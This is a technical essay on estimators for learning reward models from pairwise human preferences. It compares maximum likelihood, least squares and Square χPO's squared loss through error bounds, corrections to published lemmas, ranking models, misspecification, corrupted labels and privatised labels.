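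Sawarni and colleagues also claim that an error in the non-decision time has only a second-order effect on their estimate, but this appears to be mistaken. If every decision time is too long by $\epsilon$, a flexible model will also overestimate the mean time by $\epsilon$, and the middle term averages to zero. The minimiser is then $\mathbb{E}[c]/(\mathbb{E}[t]+\epsilon)$, whose error is first-order in $\epsilon$. With $h = 1$, an excess of 0.1 seconds lowers the estimate of a drift of 3 to 2.3, and that of a drift of 0.5 to 0.45. The orthogonal loss protects against errors in estimating the mean time, but not against a systematic error in the recorded times.

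*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same linear identity to models that adapt to a person from examples in their input. It argues that such a model cannot adapt to every new reward parameter from choice labels alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. It again uses repeated answers, here from several annotators with the same $\theta^*$. *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also belong to the literature on preference strength and response times.

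## The case for maximum likelihood

Apart from Brillinger's exception, the least-squares estimators need a number whose mean is linear in $\theta^*$. To provide one, judges have to give graded answers, compare the same pair repeatedly or have their decisions timed. Maximum likelihood needs only the 0-or-1 labels, even if each pair appears just once. In the setting that Zhu and colleagues analyse, every sample has its own prompt and answers, so a pair may never recur and there is no win rate to convert into log odds.

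The estimate is also easy to compute when rewards are linear. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood, which the MLE minimises. Its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i \sigma'(x_i^\top\theta)\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

The second derivative of the loss doesn't depend on the labels, and the slope $\sigma'$ is always positive, so the loss is convex whatever the judges answer. With a neural-network reward, the loss is no longer convex, and a search can stop at a poor local minimum. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameter still minimises the expected loss. For each pair, the expected loss is the entropy of the true answer plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones, which is zero only when the predicted and true probabilities are equal.

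A further argument for maximum likelihood is its accuracy in large samples, where no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance.

### When a finite estimate exists

A convex function, such as $e^{-t}$, need not have a minimum. The data are separated if some direction $v$ satisfies $x_i^\top v \ge 0$ whenever the first option won and $x_i^\top v \le 0$ whenever it lost, with at least one strict inequality. Moving $\theta$ along $v$ then never makes an observed answer less probable and makes at least one more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising and no finite MLE exists.

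If no such $v$ exists and the feature differences span all directions, every direction contradicts at least one answer. The log-likelihood of that answer falls without limit as $\theta$ moves in that direction, so the maximum is at a finite point. For separate items, this reduces to the 1957 condition that Hamilton and colleagues cite.

Separation is common when preferences are strong. If judges compare a single pair 100 times and the rewards differ by 5, all 100 answers agree with probability 51%. Separation is also common when there are many features. With $d$ or fewer linearly independent feature differences, some $v$ matches every answer, so a reward model with 4,000 features has no finite MLE if it is fitted to 4,000 or fewer such comparisons.

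One repair is to search only among parameters with $\|\theta\| \le B$, where a maximum always exists. Another is to add a penalty proportional to $\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Both give a finite estimate, but on separated data it depends heavily on the analyst's choice of $B$ or penalty strength. Suppose there is one feature and the first option wins all ten comparisons at $x = 1$. A norm limit gives $\hat\theta = B$. Adding $\theta^2/2$ to the total loss gives 1.63, and adding $\theta^2/20$ gives 3.36. A norm limit has no effect when the unrestricted estimate already satisfies it, whereas a penalty always shrinks the estimate.

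The four-option problem of Zhu and colleagues has this defect in one direction. Judges compare one pair $n-1$ times and another pair once, and only the single comparison gives evidence about the first weight, whose true value is $-1$. Without a norm limit, the estimate of this weight would be infinite. With their norm limit of 2 and sum-to-zero constraint, the estimate is about $-1.46$ if the better option wins the single comparison and about $1.36$ if it loses, which happens 27% of the time. More comparisons of the other pair do not improve this estimate. The error bound still holds because this direction counts for only $1/n$ in the data covariance.

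### Proving a bound without a formula for the estimate

The bound from the first section is Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise $\ell$ over $\|\theta\| \le B$ and let $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$. The truth also satisfies the norm limit, so the estimate fits the data at least as well as the truth does:

$$\ell(\hat\theta) \le \ell(\theta^*).$$

Next comes the curvature of the loss. The slope of the link is at least $\gamma$ for every parameter within the limit, so the Hessian satisfies $v^\top\nabla^2\ell(\theta)\,v \ge \gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2$ for every $v$. A second-order Taylor expansion around the truth then gives

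$$\ell(\theta^*+\Delta) \;\ge\; \ell(\theta^*) + \nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top\Delta + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

**This is the step that replaces the missing formula.** For least squares, inverting a matrix gave $\Delta$ exactly. Here $\Delta$ remains unknown, but the loss rises at least quadratically away from the truth, apart from a linear term. A parameter that fits no worse than the truth therefore cannot be far from it in the data-weighted norm unless the gradient at the truth is large. Combining the two inequalities gives

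$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; -\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top\Delta .$$

The gradient at the truth consists of noise:

$$-\nabla\ell(\theta^*) = \frac1n\sum_i\big(y_i-\sigma(x_i^\top\theta^*)\big)x_i .$$

The residuals are independent, have mean zero and stay within an interval of length 1, so they are sub-Gaussian with scale $1/2$. This is the same kind of sum as in the least-squares analysis, and the inequality of Hsu and colleagues applies to it directly. Suppose first that the data cover every direction, so that $\Sigma$ is invertible, and let $G = \|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

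$$G^2 \;\le\; \frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{4n}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $-\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top\Delta \le G\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ leaves

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac{2G}{\gamma} \;\le\; \frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

If the data miss some directions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the proof uses $\Sigma+\lambda I$ instead. Both parameters satisfy the norm limit, so $\|\Delta\| \le 2B$ and the extra $\lambda I$ adds at most $4\lambda B^2$ to the squared norm. With $G_\lambda = \|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$, which obeys the same bound as $G$, solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

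$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; \frac{2G_\lambda}{\gamma} + 2B\sqrt\lambda .$$

Up to a constant, this is $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2 n)+\lambda B^2}$, as in the lemma. Because $\lambda$ appears only in the proof and the norm, it doesn't penalize the estimate. When the data don't cover some directions, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ so that the two terms under the root are equal. Their proof omits the factor $1/2$ in the Taylor expansion, but the bound still holds because they leave the constant $C$ unspecified.

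### How small the minimum slope is

Lemma 3.1 gives the minimum slope as $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB})$, but both exponents should use $2LB$, as they do in the lemma's proof and in Theorem 4.2 of the same paper. The logistic function has slope $1/(2+e^t+e^{-t})$ at $t$, so $\gamma$ depends on the largest possible reward difference. Each option's feature vector has length at most $L$, so the difference between two of them can have length up to $2L$. The parameter has length at most $B$, so reward differences can reach $2LB$. The printed formula would be right if $L$ limited the feature differences. With $L = 1$ and $B = 2.5$, the correct $\gamma$ is 0.0066, while the printed one is 0.070 and would make the bound about ten times smaller.

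The table takes $d = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0$, and sets the leading constant to 1.

| Largest reward difference | $\gamma$ | Error bound | Largest error the assumptions allow | Comparisons for a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.97 | 4 | 9,300 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 15 | 10 | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 2,200 | 20 | 50 billion |

A leading constant of 1 is not unduly pessimistic, since the explicit bound derived above gives 18 in the second row.

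The bounds in the fourth column hold without any data. If the true and estimated reward differences both lie between $-5$ and $5$, they can't be more than 10 apart, so the bound of 15 from 10,000 comparisons adds nothing. That bound becomes informative only above about 23,000 comparisons. If reward differences only go up to 2, 10,000 comparisons are enough to give a useful bound.

### Fisher information and the large-sample error

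These large values come mostly from the proof. In large samples the MLE is close to the truth, so one can linearise its first-order condition there. Define the Fisher information per comparison as

$$I = \frac1n\sum_i \sigma'(x_i^\top\theta^*)\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

Then $0 = \nabla\ell(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla\ell(\theta^*) + I\Delta$, and so $\Delta \approx -I^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*)$. This is an explicit formula for the error, although only an approximate one. A label with win probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which under the logistic link equals the slope $\sigma'$. The gradient therefore has covariance $I/n$, and the error $\Delta$ is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance

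$$\frac1n\,I^{-1}\,I\,I^{-1} = \frac1n\,I^{-1}.$$

Each pair is now weighted by its own slope, so a few nearly certain pairs do not worsen the result for the rest. The covariance also equals the Cramér–Rao lower bound, the smallest variance any unbiased estimator can have, which is why the MLE is called asymptotically efficient.

The MLE's efficiency advantage over unweighted least squares depends on how strong the preferences are. Suppose three items have equally spaced rewards and each pair is compared equally often. At a spacing of 0.76, unweighted least squares on the log odds estimates the reward difference between the best and worst items with a variance 3% higher than the MLE's. At a spacing of 2, the variance is 90% higher. Weighted least squares with the correct weights would match the MLE in large samples, but it still requires many comparisons of each pair.

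In the same limit, $n\|\Delta\|_I^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For $d = 100$ its 95th percentile is 124, so with 10,000 comparisons $\|\Delta\|_I$ is at most about 0.11 with 95% probability. In the data-weighted norm, an error of this size would be 1.4 if every compared pair differed by 5 in reward, and 0.22 if every pair were close in reward. The worst-case bound for the same problem is 15.

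The strong-convexity proof gives a much more pessimistic bound because it combines the worst case for noise, where every label is as random as a coin toss, with the worst case for curvature, where every answer is nearly certain. No pair can be in both cases, because its noise variance and curvature both equal $\sigma'$. Combining them gives the bound a factor of $1/\gamma$, but the large-sample error in the data-weighted norm grows no faster than $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

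This also means that the misprinted version of Lemma 3.1 is true in the large-sample limit, although its proof establishes only the weaker version. At $2LB$, $1/\sqrt\gamma$ is $e^{LB}+e^{-LB}$, which is always 2 less than $1/\gamma$ at $LB$.

The asymptotic result does not tell an analyst how large a sample has to be. Liu and Harchaoui (2023), in *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance*, give a sufficient size for pairs drawn independently from one distribution. Their condition limits how quickly the curvature can change, and logistic regression satisfies it. Applied to logistic regression, their theorem states that a unique, finite estimate exists with high probability once

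$$n \;\gtrsim\; \log\frac{2d}{\delta} + \frac{R^2\,d\,\log(e/\delta)}{\lambda_{\min}(I)},$$

where $R$ limits the rate of change, $I$ is now averaged over the distribution of pairs, and $\lambda_{\min}(I)$ is its smallest eigenvalue. Above that size, $\|\Delta\|_I^2$ is at most a constant times $d\log(e/\delta)/n$. So $\gamma$ can disappear from the leading term, but nearly certain answers still raise the required sample size through $\lambda_{\min}(I)$.

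They can also raise the constant, which depends on how heavy the tails of the noise are after rescaling to unit variance. When the rewards of two options differ by 5, a win for the worse option is about 12 standard deviations from the mean.

Liu and Harchaoui also explain why confidence sets built on a single lower bound for the curvature are usually too large. Such a set is a ball, equally wide in every direction, even when the data determine some directions much better than others. Using the Hessian at the estimate gives an ellipsoid that is narrow in the well-determined directions.

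The theory of Liu and Harchaoui does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct. If the model is wrong, the MLE approaches the parameter with the smallest expected loss, and $d$ is replaced in the bound by an "effective dimension", which measures the actual noise in the gradient relative to the curvature and equals $d$ when the model holds. In the earlier three-item example, no set of Bradley–Terry rewards can produce win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%. If those were the true rates, the effective dimension would be 1.99 instead of 2, so the overall size of the noise would be almost no help in detecting that the model was wrong.

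### Rankings of more than two options

Labellers often rank $K$ answers at once. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which the labeller first picks the best answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)}$, then picks the best of the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues compare maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking with splitting it into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and running the pairwise MLE, as InstructGPT did. Splitting gives a consistent estimate, because under Plackett–Luce each pair taken on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

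Theorem 4.1 covers the full-ranking MLE and Theorem 4.2 covers splitting. With $n$ rankings and $\lambda = 0$, they give

$$\text{full ranking:}\;\; C\sqrt{\frac{K^4(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_K^2\,n}}, \qquad \text{split pairs:}\;\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,n}},$$

where $\gamma_K = e^{-4LB}$ and $\gamma$ is the pairwise minimum slope at $2LB$. For nine options and reward differences of up to 5, the first bound is almost 12,000 times the second if the unspecified constants are equal. A factor of 81 comes from $K^4$ under the root, and the rest comes from $\gamma_K$.

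Theorem 4.3 gives the large-sample distributions, which show an advantage for using the full ranking. The split estimator treats dependent pairs as independent and so weights their information imperfectly. Its large-sample variance therefore can't be lower than that of the true MLE.

The size of this loss is easy to work out when all $K$ rewards are equal. Let $\bar\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over all pairs in the rankings. The covariance matrices of the two estimates, multiplied by $n$, are then

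$$\text{full ranking:}\;\; \frac{2}{K-H_K}\,\bar\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad \text{split pairs:}\;\; \frac{8(K+1)}{3K(K-1)}\,\bar\Sigma^{-1},$$

with $H_K = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$. The next table converts them into the number of independent pairwise comparisons that would be equally informative.

| Options ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth to the full-ranking MLE | Worth to the split estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
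| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore increases the variance by 6% for four options and 14% for nine, and the increase approaches one third as $K$ grows. Software that treats the 36 pairs from nine options as independent also reports standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.8.

The two comparisons give opposite results because the finite-sample one compares upper bounds and the asymptotic one compares actual variances. For equal rewards, the noise variance and the curvature of the full-ranking likelihood both grow roughly in proportion to $K$. In the full-ranking proof, however, the bound on the squared noise grows as $K^4$, and the bound on the curvature leaves out what the extra options add. In the proof for split pairs, the noise and curvature factors cancel, so the bound does not depend on $K$. This bound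 is also loose, since it is the same for $n$ rankings of nine answers as for $n$ single comparisons.

The printed proof of Theorem 4.1 also contains an error. It replaces a matrix of rank at most $d$ by a multiple of the identity and then bounds the squared length of the whole noise vector by a multiple of $K^2(d+\log(1/\delta))$. That vector has a block for each ranking, so its squared length grows with $n$. Keeping the original matrix repairs the argument and gives the same $K^4$.

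Zhu and colleagues drew three-dimensional features and true parameters from a normal distribution, simulated between 10 and 500 rankings, and fitted both estimators with $K = 4$ and $K = 9$. Both errors shrank as the sample grew. The full-ranking MLE had the smaller error, and the gap was larger at $K = 9$, consistent with the asymptotic theory.

### Nonlinear rewards and inexact features

For rewards that are not linear in $\theta$, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term under the root, $(b_2/\gamma + b_1b_2B)B^2$, which does not shrink with more data. Here $b_1$ limits the length of the reward's gradient with respect to $\theta$, and $b_2$ limits its second derivatives. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) aim to remove this term in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and they include a table comparing their bounds with those of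 Zhu and colleagues for both linear and nonlinear rewards.

Their bound for linear rewards is

$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda+\alpha}{\alpha\,\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and must be positive. At $\lambda = 0$ this is essentially the explicit bound derived earlier, with the same worst-case slope. It gives 18 in the example with reward differences of up to 5.

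For linear rewards, the result of Chen and colleagues improves on Lemma 3.1 only by making the constants explicit. They call it tighter because the term $\lambda B^2$ in Lemma 3.1 does not vanish when $\lambda$ is fixed. But a positive $\alpha$ means that $\Sigma$ is invertible, and Lemma 3.1 then also allows $\lambda = 0$. In their proof, they omit the same factor of $1/2$ in the Taylor expansion and assume noise of twice the necessary scale, but the two cancel, so the stated constant is correct.

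The condition $\alpha > 0$ excludes some cases that Lemma 3.1 covers. For separate items, $\Sigma$ always has a zero eigenvalue, so the condition fails until the analyst fixes the reward of one item. The error stays bounded even when $\alpha = 0$, because Chen and colleagues assume a norm limit that keeps it below $2B$ in every direction. The $\lambda B^2$ term accounts for this. Their assumption therefore contradicts their argument that every such bound is meaningless when $\alpha = 0$ because the error can grow without limit in a direction the data don't cover.

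For nonlinear rewards, the new bound is an improvement because it tends to zero as $n$ grows, but it holds only if $B is smaller than a threshold that depends on the curvature of the reward. The average eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at most $4b_1^2/d$, so $\alpha$ is too, and substituting this into the threshold gives $2Bb_2 < b_1/(2d)$. The left side is the most that the gradient can change within the norm limit. For the 84-parameter network in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the gradient could change by no more than 0.6% of $b_1$. The theorem therefore covers only rewards that are almost linear over the whole search region, and an ordinary neural network is unlikely to meet that condition.

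Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the emphasis on $\alpha$ more than it supports the theorem. They trained the network on 100 simulated preferences for a running-robot task and then added 50 more. The network predicted 77% of preferences correctly when the additions were random and 96% when they were chosen to raise $\alpha$.

All of these bounds also assume that the features are known exactly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, rewards depend on a hidden state, such as what a user wants, and the learner infers that state from observations using an imperfect model. The model's errors then make the features in each comparison inexact. The paper's bound for the norm-limited Bradley–Terry MLE has a sampling term that vanishes with more comparisons, a term for the regularisation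 needed when the data miss some directions, and a term for errors in the inferred states.

More preference labels do not reduce the last of these terms while the model stays fixed. If an error $e$ in the features shifts a comparison from $x$ to $x+e$, the implied reward difference changes by $e^\top\theta^*$, which need not average to zero across comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the errors in the inferred states stay bounded over time if the hidden state's dependence on its past fades quickly enough and the observations are similar enough across states. Even then, reducing the remaining error requires a better model of the hidden state.

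## The case for squared loss on predicted probabilities

A third estimator measures squared error on the scale of probabilities. From a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \sigma(f(a_i)-f(b_i))\big)^2,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options in comparison $i$. Forecasters know this loss as the Brier score. Like maximum likelihood, it works on 0-or-1 labels, even if each pair appears only once. Unlike linear regression on those labels, it includes the link, so the expected loss is smallest at the true reward function, provided that function is among the candidates.

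### Least squares without an explicit solution

For linear rewards, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i \big(y_i-\sigma(x_i^\top\theta)\big)\,\sigma'(x_i^\top\theta)\,x_i = 0 .$$

This is the first-order condition of the MLE with an extra factor, the slope of the link, and it has no explicit solution either. The extra factor reduces the influence of comparisons with predicted probabilities near 0 or 1. In the earlier three-item example, the estimated spacing is 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the MLE and 0.87 for least squares on log odds.

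The loss is also not convex. If the model gives the observed answer probability $p$, that answer contributes $(1-p)^2$ to the loss, and the second derivative with respect to the reward difference is $2p(1-p)^2(3p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p < 1/3$. Every non-constant bounded loss has this problem, because a convex function on the real line that is bounded above must be constant.

Suppose there is one feature and eleven comparisons. In ten of them the first option leads by 0.1 units and wins, and in the other it leads by 10 units and loses. A downhill search from $\theta = 0$ stops at a local minimum near $-0.20$, where the loss is 2.56. A search from $\theta = 1$ never stops, because the loss keeps falling towards 1 as $\theta$ grows. No finite $\theta$ brings the loss down to 1, so the least-squares estimate does not exist. The MLE is finite ($-0.29$), and any reasonable search finds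 it. Which answer is preferable depends on whether the surprising label was a mistake. If it was, it is better to ignore that label, as squared loss effectively does.

With a logistic link, fitting problems of this kind are not generally convex even when rewards are linear, though Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the linear case as convex in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*.

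The non-convexity of the squared loss matters less when data are plentiful and the model is correct. With the labels replaced by their true probabilities, moving $\theta$ straight towards $\theta^*$ always lowers the loss, because each comparison's predicted probability moves towards its true value. The expected loss therefore has no minimum other than $\theta^*$ when the data cover every direction, though it can be very flat. If the predicted reward difference is $-5$ and the first option wins, the slope of the squared loss is 0.013, while that of the log loss (the negative log-likelihood of one answer) is 0.99. A search that starts with confident mistakes may correct them very slowly.

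### A bound for a finite class

The guarantee for squared loss needs neither convexity nor linear rewards. Assume that there are $N$ candidate functions, that the true one, $f^*$, is among them (an assumption called realizability), and that the pairs are fixed in advance. Let $p_i^*$ be the true win probability in comparison $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the fitted one. The fitted function has no larger loss than the truth, so expanding the squares gives

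$$\sum_i(\hat p_i-p_i^*)^2 \;\le\; 2\sum_i (y_i-p_i^*)(\hat p_i-p_i^*).$$

Now take any one candidate and let $S$ be the square root of its total squared error in probabilities. The noise $y_i - p_i^*$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $1/2$, so the sum on the right, without the factor 2, exceeds $S\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most $\delta/N$. Adding up the failure probabilities of all $N$ candidates gives at most $\delta$. Dividing the inequality by $S$ then yields, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

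$$\sum_i(\hat p_i-p_i^*)^2 \;\le\; 2\log(N/\delta).$$

The bound on the total does not grow with the number of comparisons, so the average squared error shrinks like $1/n$. With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the typical error in a probability is at most 0.058. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove the same rate in *Square χPO* for pairs drawn at random. They note that for linear rewards $\log N$ becomes $d$, up to logarithmic factors, because a fine grid of parameters can approximate the infinite set.

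The minimum slope $\gamma$ does not appear in this bound, but it returns when one converts probabilities into rewards. An error of $e$ in a reward difference changes the probability by at least $\gamma|e|$, so

$$\sum_i e_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{\gamma^2}.$$

If reward differences can reach 5, the error of 0.058 in probability becomes a bound of 8.7 on the error in reward, close to the largest possible error of 10. Zhou and colleagues use the mean value theorem for this conversion, which introduces an exponential factor into their final result. Someone who only wants to predict the next answer doesn't need the conversion, so their error bound doesn't include this factor.

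### Log loss near 0 and 1

Maximum likelihood has a matching guarantee in a different distance. The squared Hellinger distance between two predictions $p$ and $q$ of a binary answer is

$$H^2(p,q) = (\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2+(\sqrt{1-p}-\sqrt{1-q})^2,$$

in the convention of *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022); some papers include a factor of $1/2$. It suits the log loss because of a simple identity. If $\ell$ is the ratio of a candidate's probability for the observed answer to the true probability, the expected value of $\sqrt{\ell}$ is exactly $1 - H^2/2$. Multiplying over independent comparisons, a candidate far from the truth has a very small expected root likelihood ratio, so it rarely fits the data as well as the truth does.

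Markov's inequality and a union bound over the candidates turn this into

$$\sum_i H^2(\hat p_i,p_i^*) \;\le\; 2\log(N/\delta).$$

*A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (2024) gives a similar proof. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states the version averaged over random pairs and traces it to Wong and Shen (1995), van de Geer (2000) and Zhang (2006).

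For binary answers, the squared Hellinger distance $H^2(p,q)$ is never smaller than $(p-q)^2$, so the guarantee for log loss implies the one for squared loss with the same constant. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses this inequality to bound squared errors in preference probabilities from likelihoods. The converse fails near 0 and 1, where the same difference between $p$ and $q$ can give a much larger $H^2(p,q)$ than it does near 1/2.

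| True and predicted probability | Error in reward difference | Squared error | Squared Hellinger distance | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99 and 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.0004 | 0.0055 | 0.0092 |

Predicting a win probability of 0.97 instead of 0.99 triples the expected number of losses, which is easy to notice in a long record, while predicting 0.49 instead of 0.51 changes it by only about 4%. For nearby probabilities, relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is about $(p-q)^2/(2p(1-p))$, and squared Hellinger distance is half of that. Both are proportional to the squared error divided by the variance of the label, so they give an error more weight when the answers are less noisy.

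Because that variance is also the slope of the link, one of the two slope factors cancels in the conversion to rewards, and a short calculation gives

$$\sum_i e_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2\log(N/\delta)}{\gamma}$$

for maximum likelihood. In the example with a million candidates, the bound on the typical reward error is 1.6 instead of 8.7. The argument extends to linear rewards through a grid, much as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses covering numbers. For 100 parameters and reward differences of up to 10, a bound of 1 then requires about 500 million comparisons. The strong-convexity proof in the previous section needed 50 billion.

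The weaker result for squared loss is not just a weakness of the proof. In large samples, its estimate has covariance

$$\frac1n A^{-1}BA^{-1}, \qquad A = \frac1n\sum_i (\sigma_i')^2x_ix_i^\top, \quad B = \frac1n\sum_i(\sigma_i')^3x_ix_i^\top,$$

where $\sigma_i'$ is the slope at the true reward difference. For three equally spaced items, the variance of the estimated difference between the best and the worst is 4% above that of the MLE at a spacing of 0.76, and 21% above it at a spacing of 2. (The earlier figures for unweighted least squares on log odds were 3% and 90%.)

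Squared loss loses more precision relative to maximum likelihood when a few close comparisons are mixed with many obvious ones. Suppose one feature has weight zero and varies in every pair, while a second feature makes the reward difference 5 in all but the 0.07% of pairs that are close. Squared loss then estimates the first weight with ten times the variance of maximum likelihood, because it almost ignores the obvious pairs and relies heavily on the few close ones.

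### What each loss converges to under a wrong model

The two losses need not agree when no candidate has the right probabilities. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that the first option wins. For a prediction $p$, the expected losses exceed their lowest possible values by

$$\text{squared loss:}\;\; (\eta-p)^2, \qquad \text{log loss:}\;\; \eta\log\frac{\eta}{p}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-p}.$$

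As the number of comparisons grows, the squared-loss estimate therefore converges to the candidate closest to the truth in average squared error, and the log-loss estimate to the one closest in relative entropy. If the true win rates in the three-item example were 60%, 60% and 90%, these limits would be 0.70 and 0.76, so more comparisons would not bring the two estimates together.

The model can be wrong because judges make random mistakes. Suppose there is one feature, with true weight 1, and the options differ by one unit in half the comparisons and five units in the other half. If judges give the wrong answer to 5% of all questions at random, the maximum likelihood estimate of the weight converges to 0.61 and the squared loss estimate to 0.81. Under the model, upsets between options five units apart should be very rare, so minimizing log loss flattens the whole curve to give them more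 probability.

If the mistakes instead affect only the close pairs, maximum likelihood does better. When judges answer 20% of the one-unit questions wrongly and none of the five-unit questions, squared loss converges to 0.66 and maximum likelihood to 0.81. The choice between the losses therefore depends on where errors are likely to occur. Slips of attention probably affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, which favours squared loss, but confusion about similar answers mostly affects close pairs.

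General guarantees are weaker for log loss when the model is wrong. The Hellinger bound for maximum likelihood in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then has an extra term, which can be infinite even when the relative entropy is finite. This weakness is limited if predictions stay away from 0 and 1. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) bounds the average absolute error of the log-loss estimate by a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_*}$ plus a sampling term, where $\varepsilon_*$ is the smallest average absolute error of any candidate. The multiple depends only on the logarithm of the lowest allowed probability, and is about 2.2 with reward differences of up to 5. For squared loss, the same kind of bound holds with a multiple of 1.

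### Corrupted labels and Square χPO

The main argument for squared loss is that it is bounded. One label can add at most 1 to the squared loss, whereas its log loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the opposite answer. Zhou and colleagues apply this argument to χPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that trains a language model directly on comparisons, using the model's own probabilities to define an implied reward. Square χPO keeps the same implied reward but replaces the log loss with squared loss on probabilities. The related method IPO squares errors in the reward difference rather than in probabilities.

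Their corruption model comes from Huber. Each label is genuine with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise comes from an arbitrary distribution, which may differ from one comparison to the next. For clean labels, the average squared error in probabilities is of order $\log(N/\delta)/n$, and they prove that corruption adds a term of order $\alpha$. Their guarantee for the trained policy depends on the square root of this error, so it contains a $\sqrt\alpha$ term that does not shrink with more data.

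Zhou and colleagues suspect that the $\alpha$ could be $\alpha^2$, and the finite-class proof above confirms this in a line. Corruption shifts the mean of each label by at most $\alpha$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it adds at most $2\alpha\sqrt n\,S$ to the right-hand side. The result is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i(\hat p_i-p_i^*)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}}+2\alpha .$$

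With 1% of labels corrupted, the permanent error in probability is then at most 0.02, while $\sqrt\alpha$ is 0.1.

Clipping can bound log loss too, which weakens the argument for squared loss based on boundedness. Zhou and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and $R$ and clip the implied reward differences at $2R$, which would limit the log loss of any answer to slightly more than $2R$. They also credit squared loss with avoiding extreme gradients for small predicted probabilities. Log loss has an extreme gradient with respect to the probability, but its gradient with respect to the reward difference is $\sigma - y$, which never exceeds 1 in size. The gradient of squared loss with respect to the reward difference approaches zero on confident mistakes, which protects against bad labels but also slows learning from good ones.

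### Privatised labels

A judge may not want anyone to know which answer they preferred. With randomised response, a device flips each label with probability $1/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ before the analyst sees it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the device flips 38% of labels.

Square χPO corrects for the flips by rescaling the labels. Written as $\pm1$, a flipped label has a mean that is too small by the factor

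$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{e^\varepsilon+1}{e^\varepsilon-1},$$

so multiplying it by $c(\varepsilon)$ restores the correct mean. On the original scale at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this replaces the labels 1 and 0 by 2.54 and $-1.54$. The replacements are noisier, and the sampling error grows by a factor of 4.1, which is equivalent to having about 17 times fewer comparisons.

The guarantee for Square χPO bounds how much reward the trained policy loses relative to any chosen comparison policy. The bound is the sum of the two terms in the table, multiplied by factors for coverage and the range of rewards, including $e^{2R}$. In the last row, a trusted analyst sees the raw data, and only the released policy has to protect that data. The table's values are for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

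| Order of events | Factor on $\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/n}$ | Value | Corruption term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, then flipping | $c(\varepsilon)$ | 4.1 | $\sqrt\alpha$ | 0.32 |
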